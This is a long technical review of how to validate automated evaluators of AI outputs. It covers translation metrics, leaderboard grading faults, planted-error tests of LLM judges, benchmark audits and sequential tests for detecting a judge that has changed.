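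The same problem affects TASTE. A model that matches half the labels might be guessing, or it might be better than the researchers at predicting which proposals will succeed. The labels can't distinguish these cases, but the models' consistency is some evidence. Reversing the order of two proposals shifted some models' stated probabilities by as much as 25 percentage points on average, and the models that shifted most tended to match fewer labels. A better predictor's answers should not depend on which proposal comes first, so those models were more likely guessing.

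Where possible, measuring results instead of opinions avoids this problem. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) had models design a series of experiments on eight research problems while a fixed coding agent carried them out. Sherburn measured how much computing a model needed to match the best human expert's result. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). This is consistent with the results on TASTE, because deciding how to study a given problem is a different skill from deciding which problem deserves study. If Sherburn had instead asked the experts to rate the model's plans, their ratings could not have shown that the model outperformed them.

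The shop can likewise check a deadline against its returns policy, regardless of what its staff remember. It can't check friendliness this way, because it wants to measure customers' opinions. If 60% of customers find a reply friendly and 40% find it curt, a judge that predicts this split is more accurate than one that just calls the reply friendly.

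## Whether evaluators put systems in the right order

When the shop compares two chatbots, it mainly wants to know which is better. System-level agreement is how well an evaluator reproduces people's ranking of whole systems. Item-level agreement, which is agreement on single answers, is not a reliable substitute. A judge can be wrong about many answers and still pick the right chatbot, or agree fairly well with people on single answers and pick the wrong one.

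Suppose staff would give a new chatbot's answers an average of 72 points out of 100, and the old chatbot's 70. The judge's scores differ from the staff's by random errors with a standard deviation of 15 points. These errors largely cancel out when the scores are averaged, so with 100 answers from each chatbot the judge scores the better one higher 83% of the time, and with 10,000 it almost always does.

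Now suppose the judge also gives the old chatbot three extra points per answer, perhaps because the two run on related models. The old chatbot then averages 73 and the new one 72. The two-point lead has become a one-point deficit, and scoring more answers only makes the wrong result more certain:

| Chance that the judge prefers the worse chatbot | 100 answers each | 10,000 answers each |
|---|---|---|
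| Random errors only | 17% | almost 0% |
| Random errors and a three-point bias | 68% | almost 100% |

The bias would be hard to spot in the scores for individual answers. If the errors follow a bell curve, the three extra points raise the judge's mean absolute error on the old chatbot's answers only from 12.0 to 12.2.

*FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) describes an automated evaluator of translations. Adding a check for consistency across a document changed 2,726 of its 26,885 scores (10.1%) but did not change the ranking of translation systems. There were no human labels, so the ranking may have been wrong both times.

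Agreement with human labels on individual items matters even when the goal is only to rank systems. An evaluator may rank today's systems correctly despite mislabeling many items, and a later system may benefit from those mistakes. Dietz and colleagues therefore recommend comparing the labels directly as well as the rankings.

### What translation researchers learned

Translation researchers have good reason to distrust high system-level correlations. At WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation, they long checked metrics (their word for automatic evaluators) by correlating each system's average metric score with its average human score. Suppose the scores for five systems look like this:

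| System | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 73 | 72 | 71 | 70 | 30 |
| Metric | 70 | 71 | 72 | 73 | 30 |

The Pearson correlation is 0.99 because system E is terrible by both measures. Without E it is −1, because the metric ranks the four good systems in reverse order. *Mind Which Bird You Favour* (2026) cites a 2020 demonstration that real correlations were highly sensitive to such outliers. Correlations that looked high when weak systems were included fell when only the best systems were compared, and the title of the 2019 WMT results included the words "strong MT systems pose big challenges".

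In 2021 Kocmi and colleagues proposed counting pairs instead. Pairwise accuracy is the share of system pairs that a metric puts in the same order as people do, which is 4 out of 10 in the example. WMT used it until 2023 and then switched to soft pairwise accuracy, which also considers how clear each difference is. For each pair, a metric earns

1 − |p(people) − p(metric)|

where p comes from a significance test. It is near 0 if the scores clearly favour one system, near 1 if they clearly favour the other, and 0.5 if they favour neither. Suppose p is 0.45 for people and 0.55 for the metric. The two orders differ, but neither difference is clear, so the metric earns 0.90 instead of nothing. If p is 0.01 for people and 0.40 for the metric, the orders match, but the metric earns only 0.61 because it barely registered a difference that was obvious to people.

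In *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025) used this measure to compare 48 evaluators. Each evaluator scored passages from about 20 translation systems per language pair. The table shows some results for the 14 language pairs with reference translations. Evaluators share a rank when their results are too close to separate statistically.

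| Evaluator | How it works | Ranking systems | Ranking translations of one passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Language model as judge | 0.849 (1st) | 0.489 (18th) |
| Claude 4 | Language model as judge | 0.833 (2nd) | 0.352 (31st) |
| chrF | Counts letter sequences shared with the reference | 0.789 (4th) | 0.554 (2nd) |
| COMET-22 | Model trained on human ratings | 0.709 (9th) | 0.539 (8th) |
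| Sentinel-cand | Sees only the translation | 0.572 (16th) | 0.494 (17th) |
| Sentinel-src | Sees only the original text | 0.509 (19th) | 0.193 (37th) |

The two numerical columns use different measures, so only the ranks can be compared across them. GPT-4.1 was joint first at ranking systems, but on single passages it came just below a program that never sees the text being translated. Lavie and colleagues note that the passages were longer, harder and fewer than in earlier years, but they cannot fully explain the result. Ties may contribute, because a judge that gives two translations the same score gets that pair wrong unless people also scored them equally.

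Lavie and colleagues also found biases towards particular systems. Some developers had tuned their translation systems to score well on automatic metrics. When Lavie and colleagues left out the systems that might have been tuned this way, COMET-22's result rose from 0.709 to 0.770, while GPT-4.1's hardly changed. The WMT organisers' *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025), which relied on automatic scores, had warned that it might favour systems that generate several translations and pick one using an automatic score. A human ranking was to replace it.

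A statistically significant lead in an automated evaluator's scores can still be misleading. A 1.5-point gap between two systems in GPT-4.1's scores had an 80% chance of being significant, but the gap had to reach 6.1 points for an 80% chance that human scores would also show a significant difference. For BLEU, the two thresholds were 0.87 and 3.0 points. A significance test on a judge's scores only shows that the judge would probably prefer the same system on similar texts, and a biased judge's scores can easily pass it.

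Human rankings can also depend on the scoring method. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) compared methods of human scoring on eight sets of translations. Two versions of a method used at WMT ranked a human translator first, while the study's new method ranked Claude 3.5 first. A team therefore has to choose which human ranking a judge should reproduce before checking whether it does.

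The latest WMT comparison, in October 2026, again assessed evaluators on both passages and systems. Its findings are subtitled "Compact Open Models are Competitive Quality Evaluators", according to Machine Translate's *WMT26* programme.

### The Progress Illusion

Developers mostly compare slightly different versions of the same model rather than systems of very different quality. In *The Progress Illusion*, Xu, Gaur and colleagues (2025) asked whether popular evaluators can rank such similar systems. They compared the rankings from eight automatic evaluators with Chatbot Arena's ranking, which they took as the correct order.

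They used Kendall's tau, which, without ties, is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. They calculated it first for all pairs of systems, then only for pairs whose scores from the evaluator being tested differed by less than a set margin.

| Evaluator | All pairs | Gap under 10 points | Gap under 5 | Gap under 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, adjusted for length | 0.869 | 0.730 | 0.517 | 0.196 |
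| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 0.815 | 0.763 | 0.616 | 0.319 |
| AlpacaEval 1.0 | 0.583 | 0.336 | 0.235 | −0.140 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.773 | 0.470 | 0.325 | 0.207 |
| MixEval-Hard | 0.867 | 0.739 | 0.555 | 0.076 |
| MixEval | 0.808 | 0.633 | 0.333 | 0.384 |
| WildBench | 0.824 | 0.440 | too few pairs | too few pairs |
| MT-Bench | 0.788 | 0.788 | 0.788 | 0.746 |

The drop in tau from 0.869 to 0.196 for the length-adjusted AlpacaEval means that it went from putting about 93% of pairs in the right order to about 60%. Two points is also the typical improvement researchers reported on most of these evaluators. MT-Bench seems to be an exception only because its scores run from 1 to 10, which makes a two-point gap large. Researchers typically reported improvements of 0.5 points on MT-Bench, and its tau was 0.349 for gaps smaller than that.

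Xu and colleagues conclude that improvements this small are not meaningful. A single two-point gain is weak evidence, but the low correlations don't prove that the evaluators are biased, because the experiment doesn't separate bias from two other causes. First, AlpacaEval has only 805 prompts, so chance alone can give a system's win rate a standard error of nearly two points, which more prompts would reduce. Second, Chatbot Arena's order is least certain for models that are nearly equal, which lowers the correlation of even a perfect evaluator.

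It does examine one possible source of error, the choice of reference model. In AlpacaEval, a judge compares each system's answers with those of a fixed reference model, not with another new system's, and the system's score is the share of comparisons it wins. If the reference is much stronger than two systems, both lose nearly every time and their scores hardly differ, even if one is clearly better.

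Xu and colleagues tested this without an automated judge, using 55,000 human votes from Chatbot Arena. They ranked models by how often each beat a single reference model, and repeated this with ten different references. Kendall's tau with the official ranking was between 0.40 and 0.58, and was lowest for the GPT-4 version that AlpacaEval uses as its reference. That model was better than the other references at ranking the strongest quarter of models and worse at ranking the rest. So a reference tended to work best for models close to its own level.

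No such simple rule held with an automated judge. Xu and colleagues reran AlpacaEval with 20 references and 46 systems. For systems less than two points apart, tau averaged between −0.01 and 0.14, depending on how strong the references were. In a separate analysis of 21 models, WildBench, which averages results against three references, reached a tau of 0.455 for such gaps, while none of the three references alone gave a tau above zero. But using three references cost three times as much, and dividing AlpacaEval's usual number of comparisons among several references brought no consistent gain.

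The models in these experiments are obsolete, but the remedy doesn't depend on them. If the shop wants to choose between two versions of its chatbot's prompt, it should test the judge on pairs of versions that are about as similar to each other as those two. The judge's success at telling the chatbot from a much worse one is poor evidence that it can choose correctly between similar versions.

### Agent leaderboards that changed order

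A leaderboard can also be wrong because of the program that runs and records the evaluation. Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, audited two public leaderboards for AI agents, which are systems that use tools to carry out tasks. The audit used only the leaderboards' published records.

One of them, τ²-bench, tests customer-service agents and lets users score stored conversations again with newer grading code. Liu did this with four versions of the code and found three very different kinds of change:

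| Domain | What changed | What the developers announced | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | Corrections to the grading code | The corrections, with a warning that old and new scores were not comparable | 4 of 136 pairs among 17 entries reversed, and Gemini 3 Flash moved from ninth to joint fifth |
| Airline | Criteria for 14 of 50 tasks | The corrections to tasks, but no warning about comparability | Scores moved by −7 to +2.5 points, and GPT-4.1 mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet swapped places |
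| Telecom | The code misread four stored files | Nothing, since this was an unnoticed fault | The four scores fell by 59 to 82 points |

In the telecom case, the code checked for one particular agent name to determine how to replay a conversation. Four files came from a closely related agent with a different name, so the code rebuilt the test environment without the customer's tools, and every replayed customer action failed. The program printed a warning each time but still produced a score, in one case 0.17 instead of 0.99.

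Only the banking change came with an adequate warning. It was correct and well documented, but it still altered the ranking. Anyone who compares an entry graded before such a change with one graded after it may be measuring a difference between the graders.

The other leaderboard, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), had a fault that favoured one kind of agent. HAL ran the same nine models with two scaffolds. A scaffold is the software that connects a model to its tools and controls when it stops. Tool-Calling was written for the airline benchmark, and Generalist was meant for any task. Generalist scored 13 points lower on tasks involving the airline's database. But the benchmark graded a conversation only if it ended in a recognised way, as 98% of Tool-Calling's conversations and 51% of Generalist's did. HAL recorded the rest as failures.

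When Liu graded the missing conversations by the benchmark's own rules, Generalist's success rate rose from 30% to 43% and the two scaffolds tied. Across 27 individual runs, 48 of the 351 pairs of runs changed order. Generalist may not have solved all the extra tasks, because most of the gain came from tasks that only required looking something up, which the benchmark passes if the agent leaves the database unchanged. On tasks that required a change to the database, the rate rose only from 28% to 33%, but that gain was real because all 23 newly passed conversations contained the required change.

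HAL's cost figures had a similar fault. The software counted some model calls twice, so reported usage was exactly double the true figure in 70 of 134 runs and correct in 46. One run that had cost $74.99 appeared as $149.98. Because the doubling was uneven, some agents looked more expensive than others that had cost just as much. Doubling every cost would have left the order unchanged.

HAL's maintainers confirmed the faults and added notes to the leaderboard within five weeks of Liu's report, but left the published scores unchanged. Liu recommends that leaderboards show what share of each agent's runs received a grade, name the version of the grading code, and publish scores from before and after every change to that code. Likewise, if the shop rewrites its judge's instructions between testing two chatbots, it should first confirm that missing verdicts don't count as fails, then score both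 sets of stored answers with the new instructions.

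## Tests with planted errors and audits of benchmark scoring

A team can test an evaluator without asking people to score every output if it already knows what each verdict should be. Suppose the shop takes 50 answers that correctly give 14 days as the deadline for returns and that its judge passes. In one copy of each answer, the shop changes the deadline to 30 days, which the judge should fail. In a second copy, it changes "14 days" to "two weeks", which the judge should still pass. Nobody has to vote on the 100 copies, because the shop made each one right or wrong. If the judge fails 45 of the 50 wrong copies, it catches 90% of errors of this kind.

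That figure means little without the results for the reworded copies. If the judge also fails 40 of those, it is failing most altered answers whether or not they are wrong. Chen and colleagues, who made both kinds of edit to scientific claims, therefore compared seven judges only at settings where each kept its verdict after at least 90% of the harmless edits. The best, Claude Haiku 4.5, changed its verdict after 56% of the edits that called for a change.

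Planted errors can also show which part of an answer a judge is checking. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) tests judges meant to check both the reasoning and the final answer in a mathematical solution. The study made four faulty copies of each of 720 correct solutions, corrupting the reasoning and the final answer separately. Every wrong number was close to the right one, for example with two digits swapped. A judge that rejects the wrong answers but accepts the faulty reasoning is checking only the final answer. *MAWILE* (2026), a toolkit for such tests, edits the judge's instructions as well as the answers, and specifies where each type of edit applies and what should happen to the verdict.

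### When a planted error is not an error

The correct verdict is known in advance only if the edit does what its designer intended. Chen and colleagues had a language model lengthen scientific claims without changing their meaning, but it added phrases such as "as is well known", which assert something the evidence never showed even though they look like filler. In a first batch of 46 padded claims, most annotators thought that 67% had changed in meaning. Improving the model's instructions three times did not solve the problem. A simple program that rejected a list of such phrases cut the share to 11%.

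Whether an edit is harmless also depends on the criterion. In *SANE*, Ludwick and Hsiao (2026) point out that a formatting change should not affect a score for factual accuracy but may well affect one for professionalism. Extra detail can make a summary more complete but less concise. Ludwick and Hsiao had Claude Opus 5 read each judge's criterion and invent suitable edits. GPT-5.2 then checked whether each edit suited the criterion, whether the new text contained it, and whether the expected change in the score followed. Only 57% of the planned tests passed all three checks. Without the checks, they would have counted many correct verdicts as judge errors, though they did not have people confirm GPT-5.2's decisions.

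Planting errors is harder still in long records of an agent's work. Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Reliability Harness*, used GPT-4o to insert violations into 16 transcripts of agents handling harmful requests. GPT-4o's safety training interfered, and human reviewers had to rewrite parts of 14 transcripts. Claude Opus 4.5 judged 11 of the 16 transcripts with violations correctly, compared with 15 of 16 edited to meet the criteria. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better on the transcripts with violations (14 of 16) than on those edited to meet the criteria (12 of 16). With so few transcripts, chance could explain either difference.

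### Planted faults in financial spreadsheets

Poeltl, Yen and colleagues applied the method to a much larger set of criteria in *Evaluating AI Agents on Constructing Financial Spreadsheets Beyond Simple Verifiability* (2026). In their benchmark, MBABench-2.0, AI agents build financial models from scratch. Fixed rules check 20 of its 129 criteria, including whether the final figures are right. A judge based on GPT-5.6 Sol checks the other 109, such as whether formulas refer to labelled assumptions instead of containing typed-in numbers.

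For each of the 109 criteria, Poeltl and colleagues prepared one spreadsheet that clearly met it. The task's author then made a faulty copy by hand, with an unambiguous violation that took some inspection to find. The judge assessed each of the 218 spreadsheets three times, for a total of 654 verdicts. Separately, finance experts applied the full list of criteria to 12 spreadsheets that agents had produced.

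| | Planted faults | Agents' own spreadsheets |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts | 654 | 1,152 |
| Correct verdicts | 98.2% | 96.4% |
| Faults the judge missed | 3.4% | 11.1% |
| Sound items the judge wrongly flagged | 0.3% | 1.8% |

The judge made 12 mistakes on the planted faults, of which 11 were misses and one was a false alarm. Over three runs, it made no mistakes on 207 spreadsheets, one mistake on each of ten, and two on one. It caught every planted fault in at least one run.

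The 3.4% is probably too optimistic. After initial validation runs, Poeltl and colleagues repeatedly adjusted the judging setup to get consistent verdicts, for example by changing which file contents the judge received. There was only one pair of spreadsheets per criterion, so the final runs apparently reused the examples that had guided these adjustments. A second set of faults, planted after the setup was final, would have shown whether the improvements held on new examples. The test was also easier than real use, because the judge looked for one possible violation at a time, whereas in real use it checks all the applicable criteria in one conversation. And one faulty example per criterion is very little evidence of how well the judge applies that criterion to other spreadsheets.

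On the agents' own spreadsheets, the judge missed faults more than three times as often. The published rates imply that it missed about 25 of some 220 faults. This is the better estimate of its performance in use, although it comes from only 12 spreadsheets by four agents. A spreadsheet passes the benchmark if its figures are right and the judge finds no more than a few violations, which allows for false alarms. Because the judge also misses real violations, Poeltl and colleagues describe the best agent's pass rate of 16% as an upper bound.

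### Deliberately broken evaluators

Researchers can plant a fault in the evaluator, rather than in an answer, and see whether their quality checks catch it. Shahidi, Poon and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Factory*, did this at Meta. Their system builds coding benchmarks from changes that Meta's programmers made. An AI agent attempts the same change, and a judge, GPT-5.5, compares the agent's code with the programmers' and scores it from 0 to 100. Scores above a set threshold pass.

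Two automatic checks determine whether a new benchmark is usable, and neither needs human labels for individual tasks. The ordering check requires clearly stronger models to have pass rates at least five percentage points higher than weaker ones. The difficulty check requires every model's pass rate to be between 10% and 85%, since a test that every model passes cannot separate good models from bad. Shahidi and colleagues scored four Claude models' work on 52 tasks with the real judge and with five broken evaluators, and also tried a benchmark of trivial tasks.

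| Evaluator or benchmark | Strongest model passes | Weakest model passes | Model pairs in the right order | Check that rejected it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real judge | 73% | 64% | 5 of 5 | See below |
| Compares the code with another task's solution | 0% | 0% | 0 of 5 | Both |
| Reads the agent's account of its work, never the code | 96% | 90% | 5 of 5 | Difficulty |
| Sees the code but no correct solution | 100% | 90% | 5 of 5 | Difficulty |
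| Scores by length alone | 65% | 54% | 3 of 5 | Ordering |
| Passes anything above 10 out of 100 | 100% | 98% | 5 of 5 | Difficulty |
| Trivial tasks, real judge | 95% | 91% | 4 of 5 | Both |

The real judge would also have failed the ordering check, because two of its five gaps were under two points. A real difference of five points is hard to detect with 52 tasks, so Shahidi and colleagues had set a looser rule for this experiment before scoring the broken evaluators. An evaluator that missed the five-point margin could still pass if its average scores put at least four of the five pairs in the right order. The real judge passed and all the broken ones failed, but the one that scored by length would have passed with one more pair in the right order.

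The evaluator that never read the code is more worrying. It put every pair in the right order, so a team that checked only the ranking would have accepted it. It failed the difficulty check because it was too generous, but a higher threshold can fix that, and at exactly 94 it would have passed both checks. Shahidi and colleagues used thresholds between 60 and 80, so this evaluator would still have failed. However, both checks use only the models' overall results, which cannot establish what an evaluator has read.

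Planted submissions test this more directly. On 142 tasks, the real judge passed the programmers' own code every time. It never passed a solution to a different task, padding of the right length, or a change that added only a comment. Code with only half the necessary files passed 8% to 28% of the time. A judge that gave credit for length or a plausible appearance would have passed some of the padding.

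Shahidi and colleagues also tried a judge from another model family on two further benchmarks. Claude Opus 4.8 ranked the agents in the same order as GPT-5.5 but scored them about 11.5 points higher, so a team that switched judges would have to set a new pass mark. When Poeltl and colleagues replaced GPT-5.6 Sol with the stronger Fable 5.1 as the judge, scores fell by 1.9 points on average and the three agents in the comparison kept their order. A change of judge could still change the ranking in other cases, particularly when systems are nearly equal.

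Three engineers reviewed 58 of the judge's verdicts at Meta and found 40 correct, 13 arguable and five wrong. In all five wrong verdicts, the judge failed code for lacking details that the task description did not mention, such as specific setting names. The automatic checks cannot detect tasks with this flaw if those tasks lower every model's score equally. The engineers could see the judge's reasoning, which may have made them more lenient towards it, and only one engineer reviewed each task.

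### Correct answers that a marker misses

Audits like this one start from verdicts an evaluator has already given, so nobody has to guess in advance where it will go wrong. Zheng and Hsu (2026), in *Grading the Grader*, audited the marking of 153 data analysis questions, each with a single number as its answer. A system called LAMBDA answered them in long outputs that mixed code, tables and commentary. One annotator read every transcript and found that 72 of the answers were within 3% of the correct number. Zheng and Hsu compared this with three automatic markers:

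| Marker | Correct answers it credited | LAMBDA's resulting score |
|---|---|---|
| Strict, using the last number in the output | 19 of 72 (26%) | 12% |
| Strict, using numbers from the passage most relevant to the question | 62 of 72 (86%) | 41% |
| Lenient, using a language model to find and compare the answer | 70 of 72 (97%) | 46% |
| Human inspection | 72 of 72 | 47% |

The simplest marker would have given LAMBDA about a quarter of the score it deserved, mostly because it extracted the wrong number. None of the markers marked a wrong answer as correct. This suggests they were not too lenient, but with 70 passes and no errors, as many as 4% of the lenient marker's passes could still be wrong. The annotator could also see the automatic grades during the first stage of the review.

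These results also depended on follow-up messages. LAMBDA is built for conversation and ends its replies with suggestions for next steps. In one case it calculated the correct answer, 4.4, and then added a numbered list whose numbers interfered with the marking. When the output contained no clear answer, the researchers' program asked LAMBDA to reply with only a number, up to twice. These follow-ups raised the share of gradable runs from 36% to 97%. Without them, even the lenient marker would have credited 25 of the 72 correct answers, and a low score would partly reflect how LAMBDA formats its answers. That format matters if another program has to read the answers, but not if a person does.

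### Code that passes its tests

In the LAMBDA audit, the automatic markers rejected correct answers. Even an evaluator that applies its test correctly can misjudge work if the test covers too little of what people want. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, studied this problem in software. Programmers usually submit a change as a pull request, which the project's maintainers review before merging it into the main code. Most coding benchmarks skip this review and only run tests.

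METR's *Research Update* (2025) reports a small first comparison in which an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large projects and passed the tests 38% of the time. METR staff then reviewed 15 of its submissions and found none that a project could merge as it stood. Four of the 15 had passed all the tests, but one of those four still had a fault in its main function, three had inadequate documentation, and all four lacked adequate tests of their own. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix a submission that had passed.

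METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) compared automated test results with the judgments of project maintainers. Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests for tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software problems. Mixed in with these were 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged years earlier, and the maintainers were not told whether a person or a model had written the code. They accepted only 68% of the human-written changes, so METR divided the AI acceptance rates by 0.68. A model with 34% of its code accepted would therefore score 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI code that passed the tests. The models' average score was 24 percentage points lower by the maintainers' standard than by the tests (35 points without the adjustment).

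Maintainers also reviewed failed submissions for 27 problems and found that the tests had rejected a valid solution for only one, although with so few cases the true rate could be as high as 19%. The maintainers rejected some submissions for bugs, or for damage to other parts of the program, that the tests did not cover. They rejected others for verbose code or for ignoring the project's conventions, which the tests were never meant to measure. Running the same tests more carefully would not have caught either kind of problem.

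METR cautions that the models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human programmers usually revise their work after a review. The maintainers also lacked the automatic tools they normally use. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is more than a year old, so the size of the gap may have changed. But the tests still don't check the maintainers' other requirements, however good the model is.

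Other benchmarks have more marking errors. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI audited SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark it had previously recommended, and judged about 30% of the 731 public tasks to be broken. An agent-assisted review judged 27% to be broken, and experienced engineers 34%. Many tests failed working solutions because they required details that the task had not specified. Others checked too little, which the engineers named as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agent-assisted review.

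Overly strict tests lower a model's score and incomplete tests raise it, so the two faults can partly cancel out. The best models now pass 80.3% of SWE-Bench Pro. If only 70% of the tasks are sound, at least ten points of that score must come from broken tasks. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark.

The two problems also need different remedies. If the shop's evaluator marks "two weeks" wrong because the reference answer is "14 days", the shop should correct the marking. If the evaluator never checks customs advice, the shop has to add a criterion for it.

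### Faults nobody thought to plant

A planted-error test could expose either problem only if someone thinks to plant that kind of error. Ludwick and Hsiao compared their tailored edits with the fixed list in Dev and colleagues' tool. The fixed list supplied seven suitable kinds of edit for five judges and revealed no faults in the judges of professionalism and toxicity. The tailored tests supplied 108 kinds and revealed faults in all five judges. One tailored test added belittling remarks without swear words to see whether the toxicity score would rise.

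Tailored tests can also predict how well judges do on human labels. Ludwick and Hsiao ranked 11 models by their results on planted factual errors and compared that ranking with the one from a human-labelled benchmark. The Spearman correlation was 0.85 for the tailored tests and 0.10 for the fixed list. This result is encouraging but covers only one criterion, and a larger set of edits is still limited to what Claude Opus 5 could generate.

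Even for known kinds of error, the share a judge catches can differ between planted and real errors because the mix of kinds differs. Suppose the shop's judge catches 90% of wrong deadlines but only 20% of false refund promises. If the shop plants equal numbers of each, the judge catches 55% of the planted errors. If nine out of ten real errors are false refund promises, it catches only 27% of the real ones. To estimate the share of real errors its judge catches, the shop needs to know how often each kind occurs in its chatbot's real answers.

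Planted errors test the judge only on mistakes that someone thought to plant. If the chatbot starts sending customers' returns to a warehouse that closed last year, the judge's results on planted deadline and refund errors will stay the same. Staff can find such errors by reading a random sample of the answers the judge passed. If they read 100 and find nothing wrong, they can be about 95% confident that no more than 3% of all passed answers are bad. If they find the old address, the shop can plant it in other answers and measure how often the judge misses it.

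## Experiments in detecting a judge that has changed

Suppose the pass rate on the shop's dashboard falls from 75% to 65% within a week. The chatbot may have got worse or the judge may have become stricter, and the dashboard looks the same either way. The shop will withdraw a version that was working well if it wrongly blames the chatbot, or keep giving customers bad answers if it wrongly blames the judge.

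A change of judge can easily cause a fall this large. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, Guo (2026) had successive versions of several models review the same submissions to ICLR, a machine-learning conference. On 183 randomly chosen papers, Claude Opus 5.5 gave an accepting score 52 percentage points less often than Opus 4.6. On 60 papers, a newer Gemini model gave accepting scores 53 points less often than an older one. Asking for accepting scores for roughly the top 30% of submissions did not close the gap. On a smaller sample, Opus 4.6 then favoured 92% of the papers and Opus 5.5 favoured 12%. The newer version's written criticisms also contributed to the difference, so a higher pass mark does not fully explain it. When Guo removed the scores from both versions' criticisms and had each version rate them, the newer version's criticisms alone lowered the acceptance rate by 35 points.

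A newer judge may be stricter or more lenient than the one it replaces. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, compared five pairs of older and newer models on 977 Brazilian school essays, scored out of 1,000. Three of the newer models gave lower average scores and two gave higher ones. The largest change was a drop of 133 points from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6. A school's dashboard would have shown this as a sharp decline in its pupils' writing. Even a team that knows its judge has changed has to interpret the new score, because the new judge may be more accurate or may just have different biases, as Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) point out in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*.

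A team that replaces its judge on purpose can first score the same answers with both versions, but it cannot do this when a provider changes the model without announcing it. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) reviewed nine model providers and found that only five documented model names that always refer to the same version. DeepSeek, for example, kept the name "deepseek-chat" while replacing the model behind it. None of the nine gave outsiders a way to verify that the model they were using was the one described in the provider's published evaluations.

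Unannounced changes also seem fairly common. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, checked 189 model services every hour for more than four months and found suspected changes in 29 of them, 37 in total. Their program sent each model the letter "x" and recorded the probabilities of the most likely first words of the reply. Hourly checks cost about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices, but they work only if the provider discloses these probabilities, as 23% of the services on one large marketplace did. The method also responds to changes in hardware or software that may hardly affect a judge's verdicts, so an alarm is a good reason to test the judge but does not show that its scoring has changed.

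### Why repeated tests raise false alarms

The obvious test is to have the judge re-score answers that people have already labelled and check whether its scores have moved by more than chance would explain. A standard significance test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm each time it is run, so running it every week on different answers gives a 1 − 0.95⁵², or 93%, chance of at least one false alarm in a year.

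Adding each week's results to the earlier ones and testing the total is better but still unreliable. Patra and Jha (2026), in *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*, simulated studies of a treatment that had no effect. Testing the accumulating data up to 100 times and stopping at the first significant result produced a false positive in 37.6% of the studies. *Always Valid Inference* (2015) notes that the rate can reach 100% with unlimited data. A significance test allows for how far chance is likely to have moved the average at one moment, but with repeated tests the average is more likely to exceed that limit at least once.

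The shop plans to monitor its judge for as long as it uses the judge, so it doesn't know how many tests it will run and can't use that number to decide how strict each test should be. It needs a method that limits false alarms however many tests it runs.

### Anchors and bets

Yitao Li developed such a method in *Who Drifted*. It works as follows:

1. Before monitoring starts, people label a fixed set of answers, the anchor set. Nobody changes these labels afterwards.
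2. After every fifth new answer from the chatbot, the current judge re-scores one anchor, chosen at random.
3. A program calculates the rescaled gap, (judge's score − human score + 1) / 2. All scores run from 0 to 1, so the rescaled gap does too, and it is 0.5 when judge and human agree.
4. The program compares this gap with a baseline, which is the original judge's average rescaled gap over the whole anchor set. A judge that was always a little lenient therefore causes no alarm unless its leniency changes.
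5. The program places an imaginary bet that the judge has become stricter. The bettor starts with a wealth of 1, and each anchor multiplies it by

   1 + bet × (baseline − rescaled gap)

A second bettor, with the sign reversed, bets that the judge has become more lenient. If any bettor's wealth reaches a set threshold, the program raises an alarm.

If the judge has not changed, the gap equals the baseline on average, so the average multiplier is 1 and the game is fair. The size of each bet may depend on earlier anchors but not on the one about to be scored. Ville's inequality then guarantees that a bettor who starts with 1 has at most a 1-in-100 chance of ever reaching 100. This limit holds however long the process runs, so the shop can check the wealth after every anchor without raising the risk of a false alarm. In Patra and Jha's simulation, a betting method of this kind produced false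 positives in 2.2% of studies, below its guaranteed limit of 5%. Such methods usually need more data than a test planned for a single look.

The threshold depends on the number of bettors, because each one could raise a false alarm. There are two per criterion, so

threshold = 2 × number of criteria / error budget

where the error budget is the highest acceptable chance of ever raising a false alarm. With five criteria and a budget of 10%, the threshold is 2 × 5 / 0.1 = 100. Each of the ten bettors has at most a 1% chance of reaching it by luck, which adds up to at most 10%.

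The anchors show only whether the judge has changed. A separate monitor, also based on bets, tracks the chatbot. A cheap judge scores every answer, a stronger judge scores a sample, and the monitor combines the two sets of scores by prediction-powered inference. It raises an alarm if the average score for some topic and criterion falls more than 0.05 below its normal level. Because it treats the stronger judge's scores as correct, it can also raise an alarm when that judge merely becomes stricter.

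Li's rule uses the order and timing of the alarms to choose between the two explanations. If the anchors raise an alarm before the chatbot monitor does, or within a set number of answers afterward (the guard window), the verdict is that the judge changed. If the chatbot monitor raises an alarm and the guard window passes without one from the anchors, the verdict is that the system changed.

The rule favours the anchors because their answers and labels are fixed, so the chatbot cannot affect them. An anchor alarm is either due to chance or a sign that the judge has changed. An alarm from the chatbot monitor could also be due to a change in the chatbot.

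### A worked example

Suppose an update makes the judge's scores for helpfulness 0.15 lower on every anchor. Rescaling halves the difference, so each rescaled gap is 0.075 below the baseline. With a bet of 1, every anchor multiplies the first bettor's wealth by 1.075:

| Anchors re-scored since the change | New answers since the change | Wealth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 50 | 2.1 |
| 32 | 160 | 10.1 |
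| 64 | 320 | 102.4 |

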